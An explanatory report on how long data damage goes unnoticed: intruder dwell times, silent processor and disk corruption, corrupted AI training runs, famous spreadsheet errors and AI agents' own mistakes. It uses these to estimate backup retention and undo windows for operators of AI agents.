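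At least one copy should be immutable or deliberately delayed. Nobody, not even an administrator, can alter or delete an immutable copy before a set date. Grigorev's new deletion protection would stop an accidental "destroy", but it is weaker because anyone with sufficient rights can switch it off. A delayed replica applies each change some hours after the main database does. If the delay is 12 hours and an agent starts merging customers at midnight, an engineer who notices at nine in the morning can stop the replica before it applies any of the merges. If damage takes weeks to notice, a delayed replica is useless, and an immutable copy helps only if it predates the damage.

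The last thing to check is when someone most recently restored a copy and what they found. Every night, Grigorev now has a program build a new database from the automatic backup and run a simple query on it. The build takes 20 to 30 minutes. Railway advises customers to write down how long a test restore took and how old the copy was. At GitLab, a test restore would have exposed both the empty storage and the 18-hour wait.

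A restore test should also check the contents of the backup. Railway suggests comparing each table's row count with that of the same table in the live database, which would reveal an empty or incomplete backup. This check would miss the 50 wrongly merged customers, because the backup and the live database would contain the same errors. To find those errors, someone would have to compare a sample of records with a copy from before the agent started, or with the customers' original orders.

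## How long intruders go unnoticed in computer networks

How old a clean copy needs to be depends on how long damage stays hidden. Few fields publish regular figures on this, but computer security does. Mandiant has released statistics from its investigations since 2010, including dwell time, the time an intruder is inside a network before being detected. In 2025 the median was 14 days. That is shorter than many of the retention periods that cloud and office services offer, but more than one case in ten lasted over six months.

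### How Mandiant measures it

Mandiant's investigators look for the earliest evidence of the intruder and count the days from then until detection. Each year's figure covers the attacks they identified that year, including some that began long before.

Dwell time starts when the intruder gets in, whereas D starts when the damage happens. If a ransomware group explores a network for a week and then encrypts everything in an hour, the dwell time is seven days, but D for the encrypted files may be minutes. For a spy who starts copying documents on the first day, the two are nearly equal.

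Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* gives the following medians, in days:

| Year | All cases | Victim found the intruder | Someone else told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | No figure | No figure |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 |

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the recent rise mainly to spies and to North Korean IT workers who take jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for their government. Both kinds of intruder want to stay for a long time. The median time before detection was 122 days for each, and several of the IT workers went undetected for more than a year.

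### Who notices the intruder

In 2025, 52% of victims found the intrusion themselves, up from 6% in 2011. Outsiders such as the police or a security company told another 34%, and the attackers told the remaining 14%, usually in a ransom note.

Victims who found the intruder themselves took a median of 9 days, while those who heard from an outsider took 25. Outsiders mostly get the chance to report an intrusion when the victim's own staff have missed it, so their cases would tend to be longer anyway, and the difference doesn't prove that relying on outsiders adds 16 days. The gap also varies widely by region. The two figures were 7 and 38 days in Japan and the Asia-Pacific, but 19 and 21 days in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

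The jump from 11 to 25 days in the last column of the table probably comes from a change in which cases were counted. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) presents it as a rise in the time victims took to hear from others. But *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives separate figures for 2024 of 26 days when an outsider told the victim and 5 days when the attacker did. The 11 days seems to combine the two groups, whereas the 25 days excludes cases where the attacker told the victim. For warnings from outsiders alone, the time hardly changed, going from 26 days to 25.

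### Why ransomware shortens the median

A ransomware group can't collect a ransom until the victim knows about the attack, so it announces itself. In 2025, victims learned of the attack from the attacker in 44% of ransomware cases, after a median of five days. The five-day median measures how long the attackers needed to prepare, and is very weak evidence of how well the victims were monitoring their networks.

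Intruders who steal data without encrypting it also choose when to reveal themselves. In August 2025 intruders broke into companies through a flaw in Oracle's business software. In September a group claiming a link to the CL0P extortion gang emailed the victims to say it had their documents. If the thieves had wanted the documents for their own use, they would have had no reason to write, and the break-ins might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

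According to Google Cloud (2024), ransomware helped bring the median time that intruders went unnoticed down from 16 days in 2022 to 10 in 2023. But ransomware can't account for much of the 2025 figure, because only 13% of that year's investigations involved it. Among the other 87%, 40.5% of intrusions were discovered within a week, compared with 41.5% of all cases, so leaving ransomware out would probably raise the median by only a few days. Defenders seem to have improved. When victims found the intruder themselves, the median fell from 56 days in 2015 to 9 in 2025, although the mix of attacks also changed over those years.

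### The cases that last for months

The median gives no idea of how long the slowest discoveries take. Mandiant also publishes the share of cases in each range of dwell times:

| Dwell time | All cases, 2018 | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week or less | 15.0% | 41.5% | 48.1% |
| 8 to 30 days | 16.0% | 20.1% | 29.6% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 36.0% | 26.7% | 18.5% |
| 6 months to a year | 13.0% | 5.6% | 3.7% |
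| 1 to 5 years | 18.0% | 5.8% | 0% |
| 5 years or more | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0% |

In 2025, 38.3% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated lasted more than 30 days, and 11.6% lasted more than six months. The share lasting more than six months was 32% in 2018 and 13.4% in 2024. Between 2024 and 2025, that share fell while the median duration rose, and the share lasting between a week and six months grew.

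Some of the longest intrusions involved BRICKSTORM, a program that gives an intruder a hidden way back into a network. These intrusions lasted 393 days on average. The spies who used the program often worked from network equipment that can't run ordinary security software. They also collected genuine passwords, so their activity looked like the work of the company's own administrators.

Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money, and even those that keep them for 360 would have lost the records of how an average BRICKSTORM intrusion began. Detailed recordings of activity on individual computers are often kept for only 7 to 30 days. By the time someone finds the intruder, there may be no record of when or how the break-in happened. Similarly, if the log of an AI agent's commands expires after 90 days and someone notices the damage from its mistake on day 120, a clean backup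 may still exist, but responders will have to open one copy after another to find it.

Missing logs can also make recorded dwell times too short. If the earliest surviving trace of an intruder is three months old, investigators may record a dwell time of three months even if the intrusion began a year ago.

### Intrusions missing from the data

Dwell-time figures leave out intrusions that nobody ever discovers. Suppose, for illustration, that for every 80 intrusions people find, 20 more stay hidden for good. The median of all 100 is roughly the 50th shortest, which comes 62.5% of the way through the 80 known cases. In Mandiant's data, victims discovered 61.6% of intrusions within 30 days, so the true median would be slightly more than a month, instead of the 14 days for known cases. Nobody knows how many intrusions stay hidden, but any that do push the true median up.

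Mandiant also sees only the organisations that hire it. A company whose staff catch an intruder on the first afternoon may never call an investigator, and leaving out such cases makes the published median too long. The choice of cases also affects Sophos's figures. According to SecurityBrief UK, the median dwell time in Sophos's review of attacks dropped from four days to two because Sophos had added cases from its monitoring service, whose staff watch customers' networks. The drop is therefore not evidence that organisations in general notice attacks sooner.

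IBM's annual study of data breaches gives a far higher number, a mean of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 days to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The study surveyed 602 organisations that had a security incident between March 2025 and February 2026 (Alston Privacy, 2026).

Much of the difference between 14 days and 183 comes from comparing a median with a mean. Mandiant's mean, estimated roughly from its published ranges, would be about 45 days if every case had lasted only the shortest time in its range. It would be about 116 days if each case had lasted to the middle of its range, and those in the top range exactly five years. In the second estimate, the 11.6% of cases that lasted over six months contribute about 70% of all the days. The remaining gap could come from the different organisations in each study, or from the difference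 between a survey and a forensic investigation.

### Comparing intruders with agents

Once someone suspects a problem, an agent's mistake should be easier to trace than a break-in, because agents usually don't try to hide their mistakes. Attackers removed traces of their activity in about a quarter of Mandiant's 2025 cases. The agent that merged the wrong customers had no reason to do that, so its commands should stay in the log for as long as the company keeps it.

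Somebody has to suspect that an AI agent has made a mistake before anyone investigates. Companies pay for software and staff to look for intruders, and police forces and security firms warn victims who have missed the signs. Nobody does the same for customer records that an agent has wrongly merged. Security software is poorly suited to finding these errors because it looks for activity that doesn't belong on the network, and the company gave the agent its login and asked it to change the records.

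The North Korean IT workers resemble AI agents more closely than the hackers do, in that their employers hired them, gave them accounts and presumably saw their work. Half of the cases still lasted longer than 122 days. But the workers were hiding their identities, and an employer checking the quality of their work might have found nothing wrong with it.

One of Mandiant's cases suggests how much it helps when people are watching for intruders. An employee downloaded a doctored copy of a popular program, which let in a group that stole a large amount of customer data and then deployed ransomware. While Mandiant was helping the company recover, someone there downloaded another doctored program and a second group got in. The security team was now on alert and removed the second group within two hours of its entering the network. Few companies could stay that attentive for long, and this one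 already had outside investigators at work.

An operator planning for an agent's mistakes cannot use any of these dwell times as D. They depend on what attackers want, how many of them send ransom notes and which victims call Mandiant, none of which has anything to do with an agent's errors. The true D for an agent could be lower, because its actions are not hidden, or higher, because nobody is checking them.

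The long tail of detection times is more likely to carry over to AI agents' mistakes. People find the conspicuous cases in the first days, and the remaining ones are hard to see, whether or not anyone is hiding them. People quickly notice a deleted database that takes down a website, just as they notice a ransom note, but 50 mixed-up records can go undetected for as long as a spy in a network. An operator choosing a retention period should therefore consider the slow cases rather than the median.

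Outsiders will probably discover agents' mistakes, as they do intrusions. But unlike a police officer who calls about a break-in, the customer with the strange bill and the Google Music user with the skipped tracks didn't know what had gone wrong. A company that relies on such reports needs support staff who know what the agent has been changing, so they can connect complaints to those changes.

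## How long faulty processors and disks corrupt data unnoticed

Intruders go unnoticed partly because they hide, but a faulty processor's wrong answers can go unnoticed for months because the machine doesn't report an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and faulty software can cause it too. An agent's plausible but wrong edit poses much the same problem. Companies with very large data centres have studied the hardware version for years, and their figures suggest that D depends heavily on how often someone checks.

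### How a processor gives a wrong answer

Server memory stores a few extra bits with each piece of data, so the hardware can detect a flipped bit and often repair it. Many of the circuits that do calculations have no such protection. If a defect makes one of them multiply 2 by 3 and get 5, the program receives the 5 and continues running.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook, now Meta. The company stored files compressed and unpacked them on request. Before unpacking a file, the software calculated its size and skipped it if the result was zero. For one file this meant raising 1.1 to the power 53, which is about 156, but the processor returned 0. The software therefore treated the file as empty and never wrote it to the database. The fault was discovered only when database rows were missing and an application reported lost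 data.

Finding the cause was slow because the job ran on many machines and failed only occasionally, so engineers had to log every step on all of them to find the bad one. The bad machine's system logs contained no errors. The engineers eventually traced the fault to core 59, one of the processor's independent calculating units. That core got 1.1 to the power 53 wrong every time, although it got 1.1 to the power 52 right. For 1.1 to the power 107, it returned 32,809 instead of 26,854, an error nobody would spot by looking at the result. To isolate the faulty instruction, the engineers cut 430,000 lines of machine code down to 60. Dixit and colleagues warn that such errors can take months to debug, which makes R long as well as D.

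In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported similar faults at Google. They called the affected cores "mercurial" and noted that manufacturing tests had missed them. A small change to a program could make it much more or less reliable on such a core.

A processor that passes a test today may fail it later. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Meta in which engineers ran the same calculation on a device once a day. The device gave the right answer for six months and then a wrong one. Whether a faulty processor makes an error also depends on its temperature, its voltage and what it was doing just before. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) reports on an analysis of 100 defective Google servers, in which a single-instruction test reproduced the error on only one. The others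 needed longer sequences of instructions, in some cases a whole program.

### Where Google finds its defective machines

In 2025 Meta put the rate of silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives about the same rate for Google, ranging from 318 to 1,857 faulty processors per million across 11 types of machine. Mitra and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound because their tests miss some faults. At a rate of one in a thousand, a company with 20 processors has a 98% chance that none is faulty, while a data centre with 100,000 should expect about a hundred faulty ones.

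Faulty processors are hard to catch because most of their answers are right. In Google's tests of two types of machine, the median faulty processor produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. A test lasting a few days would usually miss a processor like that.

Mitra and colleagues also report how Google found the defective machines of one widely used type, including those whose defects caused crashes rather than silent errors:

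| How Google found the defect | Share of defective machines |
|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | 12% |
| Tests after deployment | 29% |
| System-health forensics | 49% |
| Checks built into users' services | 10% |

Each row includes only the machines that the methods above it had missed, so the 10% doesn't measure how well the services' own checks would work alone. Google found 88% of the defective machines after they had gone into service. Better testing before then would not have caught all of these, because some defects develop with use. Of the faulty chips that Google sent back to manufacturers for analysis, 29% failed tests they had previously passed, although Google didn't choose those chips at random.

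In its forensics, Google looks for cores with a suspicious share of crashes, because a core that miscalculates often causes crashes too. One rule flags a core if its machine has had at least five operating-system crashes in 30 days, at least 80% of them on that core, and in at least three different parts of the code. A software bug would be more likely to crash the same part of the code on any core. More than 70% of the cores the rule flagged turned out to corrupt data silently. But the rule can't flag a core until there have been several crashes, and it can't find a core that gives wrong answers without causing crashes.

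### Six months or 15 days

Meta uses two testing schemes that differ mainly in when they run. Fleetscanner tests a machine when it is already out of service for an upgrade or repair. Ripple runs very short tests while the machine does its normal work. In 2022 Dixit and colleagues compared the two on one family of processor defects:

| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a test | Minutes | Less than a second |
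| Number of tests | 68 million in total | 2.5 billion a month |
| Time to find the 70% of faults that both can detect | About 6 months | About 15 days |
| Faults that only this scheme finds | 23% | 7% |

Ripple is faster because it doesn't have to wait for maintenance. But engineers had to adjust it to each kind of work so that it wouldn't slow the machine down, and leave out tests that were too long or disruptive. That helps explain why only Fleetscanner finds 23% of the faults. The 7% that Ripple alone finds appear only when a processor switches rapidly between tests and ordinary work. The percentages cover faults that at least one scheme found, so they leave out undiscovered faults, just as figures for intruders' dwell times leave out undiscovered intrusions.

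Meta has since sped up Fleetscanner, which now covers all its machines every 45 to 60 days, but still considers this too slow for some faults.

The effect of the interval on D is easy to estimate. Suppose tests run every T days, a fault can begin at any time, and each test has a probability p of catching it. Then

average D = T × (1/p − 1/2)

With a perfect test every 60 days, a fault goes undetected for 30 days on average, but about four faults in ten would last longer than the 35 days for which the company in the customer example keeps its backups. If the test catches the fault only half the time, the average rises to 90 days. Testing more often doesn't help with a fault that the test cannot detect at all.

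### Disks and scrubbing

Disks can also lose data without anyone noticing. Part of a disk may become unreadable or return something other than what the computer wrote there, and this latent error stays hidden until someone reads the data. For an old backup, that may not happen until someone needs to restore it.

Storage systems detect altered data with a checksum, a short number that they calculate from the data when writing it. The system recalculates the number when it reads the data back, and a mismatch reveals the damage. Because this check happens only when something reads the data, many systems also scrub their disks, which means they periodically read everything, including files nobody has opened for years, and repair bad sections from another copy. A system that scrubs every two weeks finds any damage that a checksum can detect within about two weeks. Without scrubbing, the damage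 could go unnoticed until the other copy has also gone bad and the system can no longer repair the data.

Such damage is common enough to matter in a large system. In *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (2008), Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues examined 1.53 million disk drives over 41 months and found more than 400,000 checksum mismatches. Cheaper drives developed them about ten times as often as more expensive ones. Mismatches tended to occur close together on the same disk, so one mismatch is a good reason to check the rest of the disk immediately. The drives are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

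A checksum shows only that the data hasn't changed since the system wrote it. If a faulty core calculates a wrong price and the system stores it, the checksum will match the wrong price indefinitely. The 50 wrongly merged customer records would pass every scrub for the same reason, so someone has to check what the records say. How often they do this limits how much damage can build up. If the agent made 50 wrong merges every night, a thorough weekly check would find at most 350, while a check every 60 days could find 3,000.

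### Corrupted AI training runs

Each step in training an AI model builds on the last. Over thousands of steps, many processors together adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If one processor contributes a wrong adjustment, the error goes into the shared weights, affects every later step, and is saved in every later checkpoint.

In its report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), Google said it expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to such corruption.

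For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent corruption. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, under conditions where two healthy machines would produce identical results. The loss, a measure of prediction error that engineers watch during training, was nearly the same on both, but the weights drifted apart. One faulty machine matched the healthy machine exactly until step 450 and then began to diverge. Some of the 15 had been healthy when customers first used them for training.

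Faulty processors can change a model's weights without making it less accurate. When Ma and colleagues trained an existing model further on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from that model's no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one faulty machine the loss jumped near the end of training, and the model's accuracy on a reading test was 0%, compared with 91% on the healthy machine. On two others the loss jumped earlier, and the models had time to recover.

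Larger simulations had similar results. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) trained small language models 7,664 times with simulated permanent faults in one processor. Between 57% and 76% of the runs, depending on the model and the number format, ended with normal predictive quality. Some of the others crashed, which at least alerts the engineers. In the runs they call "silent degradation", the model finished training without an alarm but was worse. In "gradual drift", even the loss looked normal, but models of this kind scored lower on later language tests.

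The usual alarm is triggered by infinity or "not a number", the code a computer uses for an undefined result. Tung, Huang and colleagues simulated faults in an NVIDIA processor for *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) and found that only 1.01% of the corrupted values were either one. About half were zeros, like core 59's answer. The alarm may catch more than 1% of faults, because a single undefined value can spread through later calculations, but it can't detect a wrong number that looks ordinary.

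A sudden jump in the loss is also an unreliable sign of lasting damage. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, introduced errors into different parts of small language models. The errors that disturbed the loss most at first tended to fade. The most lasting damage came from errors that had only a modest effect at first, in the calculations that determine how much weight the model gives each earlier word.

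Altenbernd and colleagues tested how the length of a fault affects the damage by simulating faults that lasted between one and nine consecutive training steps. After a one-step fault, the final loss was 4.30, the same as without a fault. The loss rose steadily with longer faults, reaching 4.35 after nine steps. In longer runs with repeated faults, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps.

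They then added a check after every step, which repeated the step if the weights had changed suspiciously. This returned the final loss to normal and slowed training by only about 1%. The models were small, each trained on a single processor, and the researchers turned the fault off while repeating a step, whereas a real defect might produce another wrong answer. Still, because the check ran after every step, they never had to go back more than one step.

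Without such a check, engineers have to find a clean checkpoint. Meta reports that subtle corruption of a model's adjustments can take weeks or months to show, by which time restarting from a checkpoint may not help. The newest checkpoint preserves the most work but is also the most likely to contain the damage.

*SCOUT* (2026) describes a system that tests checkpoints for corruption before anyone relies on them. It regularly repeats part of the training and compares the results, and it certifies a checkpoint only after a further round of these tests. If a machine has merely become slow, the system restarts from the latest checkpoint. If it confirms corruption, it returns to the last certified checkpoint and discards the work done since. A company could likewise keep the last backup of its agent's work whose records someone has checked until a newer one passes the same check.

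## Spreadsheet and analysis errors found after decisions were made

Anyone can correct a wrong formula years later if the spreadsheet still exists, but by then people may have spent money or changed a policy because of the result. In three well-documented cases, the data had survived and the correction was simple, but nobody found the error until others had acted on the incorrect results.

| | Reinhart and Rogoff's debt paper | JPMorgan's risk model | England's Covid-19 cases |
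|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A formula left out 5 of 20 countries | A formula divided by a sum instead of an average | Oversized files held back positive test results |
| Made | By January 2010 | Before the trading losses of 2012 | 25 September to 2 October 2020 |
| Found | April 2013 | After the losses | Night of 2 October 2020 |
| Found by | A graduate student at another university | The bank's own model reviewers | Public Health England |
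| Already decided | Politicians had cited the paper in support of budget cuts | Traders had taken the positions that lost the money | Contact tracers had worked from incomplete lists for a week |

### Five missing countries

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", which compared growth in 20 rich countries at different levels of government debt. The paper reported that between 1946 and 2009, growth averaged 2.8% a year when debt was between 60% and 90% of GDP (a country's yearly output), and −0.1% when debt was above 90%.

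Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, kept failing to reproduce these numbers. Robert Pollin, one of his professors, assumed Herndon had made a mistake and took about a month to change his mind, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Reinhart and Rogoff had put their data online, but without the exact series, years and methods behind the paper. On 4 April 2013 they sent Herndon and his co-authors their working spreadsheet. *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) explains that the spreadsheet's formula averaged lines 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark, the first five countries alphabetically. Herndon and his co-authors published their findings 11 days after receiving the file. The error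 had gone unnoticed for more than three years, at least partly because outsiders couldn't see the formula.

The formula had less effect on the result than its fame suggests. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% in those years, and Reinhart and Rogoff had already left out the high-debt years of Australia and Canada on purpose. In the top category, the formula therefore removed only Belgium, which grew by 2.6% a year on average. The seven remaining countries' averages add up to −0.5, so putting Belgium back gives

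(−0.5 + 2.6) / 8 ≈ 0.3%

Herndon and colleagues' figure is 2.2%. Most of the difference from Reinhart and Rogoff's −0.1% comes from restoring the years that Reinhart and Rogoff had excluded on purpose and from giving every year equal weight. Reinhart and Rogoff had given every country equal weight, so one bad year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in the United Kingdom. They admitted the formula error but defended their weighting. Herndon and colleagues concede that there could be an argument against giving 19 British years 19 times the weight of one New Zealand year. The World Economic Forum's guide wrongly attributes the −0.1% to the Excel error alone.

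By the time the error became public, Reinhart had presented the findings to the budget committee of the US House of Representatives. Congressman Paul Ryan had cited the paper in a budget plan as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth, and the House had passed the plan. George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's leading economic official, had also cited it often. A Google Scholar search found more than 500 works by others that mentioned the paper, and these stayed the same after the spreadsheet was corrected.

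The paper's effect on policy is disputed. Herndon and colleagues call it an "indisputable fact" that the paper gave critical intellectual support to austerity (cuts in public spending to reduce debt). Their evidence shows that politicians cited the paper, but not that they would have chosen differently without it. Some may have wanted the cuts anyway and welcomed a respectable source. The formula error alone probably changed very little, because growth of 0.3% would still have looked alarming next to 2.8%.

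### A risk figure that was too low

JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion on credit trades in 2012, according to Fortune's *Damn Excel* (2013). The unit responsible had adopted a new model for calculating value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a short period. The bank's investigation, quoted in *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013), found that the model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets and that employees copied data from one to the next by hand. The bank's Model Review Group had noticed the copying before the losses, but it approved the model anyway and said that someone should automate the process.

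After the trades went wrong, the group discovered that nobody had done so and found several errors. In one step, the spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the model's developer had meant to divide by their average. For a rate that rises from 100 to 110, this gives 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The bank's investigators concluded that this error probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the value at risk.

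Kwak argues that the bank wouldn't have allowed such large bets if the risk figure had been higher. That is plausible, but the formula was one of several failings. In its *Form 8-K* (2013), a notice to investors about the investigation, JPMorgan Chase also lists changes to the unit's governance, controls and risk management. Kwak doesn't estimate how much of the loss came from the formula. Correcting the formula took one edit but could not recover any of the lost money.

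Kwak also explains that nobody caught the error sooner because it let the traders do what they already wanted to do, so they had no reason to look for it. If the spreadsheet had doubled the measured volatility instead, the limits would have stopped them, and they would have had every reason to examine the model. The same could happen with an agent that calculates invoices. Customers will complain if it overcharges them, but few will write in if it undercharges them. An operator who relies on complaints will therefore have a much longer D for undercharging than for overcharging.

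### A week of missing Covid cases

In autumn 2020 Public Health England, the agency that collected England's test results, loaded positive tests into its reporting system through files with a size limit. Some files exceeded the limit, as the agency confirmed in UKAuthority's *PHE confirms file size issue caused Covid-19 undercounting*. The results that didn't fit were missing from that week's daily figures and were late reaching the contact tracers, who phoned people who had been near an infected person. Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) counts 15,841 missing cases over eight days, mostly from the last few days.

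The agency noticed the problem on the night of Friday 2 October. By 1 a.m. it had passed every outstanding case to the tracing system, according to a UK government answer to a *Parliamentary Written Question* (2020). D was therefore about a week for the earliest cases, and R was a few hours. No test results were permanently lost, and the people who tested positive had received their results on time.

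Their contacts had not received a call, however, and some were presumably infecting others in the meantime. Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, compared areas of England that the error had, by chance, affected to different degrees. Infections and deaths later rose more in the areas with more delayed cases. Their conservative estimate associates the delay with more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 additional deaths. This is about eight infections for each delayed case, so many would have to be people infected further down the chain. The estimate also depends on the more affected areas not having differed in some other way that influenced infections and deaths. But even if the true number is far smaller, loading the missing rows on 3 October could not undo those infections.

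The health secretary, Matt Hancock, told Parliament on 5 October that the government had already decided in July to replace the system, Digital Health reported.

### How many errors a reviewer finds

Experiments suggest that even if a company had someone check each spreadsheet before use, the check would miss a good part of the errors.

Errors are common to begin with. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, combines 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, each working alone, built spreadsheets for a set task. On average, 3.9% of the cells were wrong. That is close to the rate at which programmers make errors per line of code, and it adds up when a final figure depends on many cells. If each of n cells has the same independent chance e of being wrong, and any error affects the result, then

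chance of a wrong final figure = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 3.9%, the chance is 63% for a figure that depends on 25 cells and 98% for one that depends on 100.

Spreadsheets in real use also contain many errors. Panko lists 85 spreadsheets that professional auditors and other specialists examined between 1995 and 2001, usually for several days each. They found at least one error in 94% of them. Companies may have sent the auditors the spreadsheets that worried them most, which would make this share too high for spreadsheets in general. Many of the errors were probably harmless. In *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheets in financial reporting, two heads of auditing firms estimated that about 5% of all spreadsheets contain a "show stopper".

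Researchers measure how well people find spreadsheet errors by giving them a spreadsheet with known errors and counting how many each person reports. Across nine such experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people found 60% of the errors on average. Some errors were much harder to find than others. In a 2004 experiment by Anderson, experienced developers looked for 14 errors, and none of them found all 14. Each of the seven hardest errors was found by fewer than 40% of the developers, and each of the three hardest by fewer than 10%. Experience may not help much, since an earlier experiment by Galletta and colleagues found that experienced users worked faster than less experienced ones but found no more errors.

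Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), an earlier review of this research, reports that even a group checking every cell catches only about 80% of errors. Three people who each had an independent 60% chance of finding each error would together find 94% of errors. Groups probably fall short of this because their members tend to miss the same difficult errors.

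These detection rates give a rough estimate of D when someone reviews a spreadsheet regularly. With one review every 30 days, the formula used earlier for hardware tests gives an average D of 35 days for an error that a reviewer has a 60% chance of catching, and 285 days for one with a 10% chance. The real figures are probably higher, because the formula treats each review as independent, and a reviewer who has missed an error once will often miss it again.

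Panko warns that people are especially bad at noticing omissions. Reinhart and Rogoff's missing countries and England's missing cases were both omissions, and every number left in the calculation could be correct. Counting the numbers would have revealed the problem, even though rereading them wouldn't have. Reinhart and Rogoff's formula, for example, covered 15 lines in a study of 20 countries.

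People made all the spreadsheets in these studies, so an agent's error rate could be higher or lower. The detection rates are more likely to apply to agents' work, because someone who receives a finished spreadsheet from an agent has much the same task as the participants in the experiments. That person also hasn't built the spreadsheet step by step, and might have noticed a mistake while doing so. Inspecting a spreadsheet takes several days, and an agent can produce them far faster than that.

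### The first decision ends the window

When other people will rely on an agent's output, the undo window ends at the first decision based on it, even if the old version of the file remains available for months longer. The window for the customer records therefore closed on day 9, with the first statements. If people can reasonably cancel the decision, the window stays open until they no longer can.

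To find the date, an operator first needs to know where the output goes. Most destinations can be found from the file's sharing list, links from other workbooks, scheduled imports and email attachments. If the agent is updating a regular report, the access log for the previous edition shows who opened it and how soon. The operator then asks each recipient what they will decide with the output, when they will decide it, and how late they could still change their mind. Payment runs, board meetings and filing deadlines are usually already on a calendar.

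Suppose an agent updates a company's sales forecast at 18:00 on Monday, and the company keeps old versions of the file for 30 days. The operator finds three uses:

| Use of the forecast | When it happens | Last chance to reverse it cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing software imports the figures | Tuesday, 02:00 | Wednesday, 09:00, by importing them again |
| The software sends orders to suppliers | Wednesday, 09:00 | None, because suppliers charge for cancellations |
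| Managers set the hiring budget | Friday, 14:00 | The following Friday |

W runs from Monday at 18:00 to Wednesday at 09:00, which is 39 hours. R here has to cover the whole repair, because the correction must be complete by 09:00. If correcting the forecast and importing it again would take three hours, someone has to notice a mistake within 36 hours, by 06:00 on Wednesday. Nobody is in the office at that hour, so someone has to notice it by the end of Tuesday's working day. A single review on Tuesday would catch about 60% of the errors if the reviewer did as well as the average participant in the experiments.

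Once a figure is published, no one has a complete list of the people who received it to ask whether they acted on it. Reinhart and Rogoff wrote about their findings in the *Financial Times* in January 2010, and from then on any reader could act on them without telling anyone. An operator whose agent publishes results should assume that W ends at publication, leaving no time to catch a mistake afterwards.

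## How long AI agents' own mistakes stay hidden

When an AI agent makes a mistake that ruins a task, evidence of it typically appears about 10 to 17 steps later, where a step is one round of deciding what to do and doing it. Those steps may take only minutes, but people can take far longer to see the evidence. The owner of one assistant system investigated 22 hidden failures, which lasted between 13 hours and 60 days.

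### From the mistake to the first sign of it

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a set of tests in which an automatic check at the end determines whether the agent succeeded. A model drafted notes on each run, and two people then read the run and identified three moments in it. The table shows these moments for one run, in which the agent had to build a website, and for all the failed runs.

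| Moment | Meaning | Website run | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The mistake that made the run fail | Step 2 | Step 7 |
| Lock-in | The point after which the agent never got back on course | Step 6 | Step 12 |
| First visible sign | The first output showing that something is wrong | Step 23 | Step 16 |

The agent was supposed to build the website in a particular project folder. At step 2 it ran a command to find that folder and move into it. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, and it wrote every page of the site there without seeing an error message. At step 23 it tried to save the work with Git and got an error because the folder wasn't a Git repository.

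Within a run, agents had a median of one step in which to correct a decisive error, although the medians in the table might suggest about five. In 39% of the runs the agent never got back on course after the error itself, while in 239 runs it could still have done so more than ten steps later. The median for the first visible sign leaves out runs that never showed one.

The undo window can stay open after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues call an error unrecoverable if they never saw the agent recover from it, but someone else might have been able to fix it. A person who looked at the website run at step 10 could have moved the files to the right folder in a minute. The one-step median is a reason not to expect the agent to repair its own decisive errors, but W still depends on what the agent has changed and who has acted on those changes.

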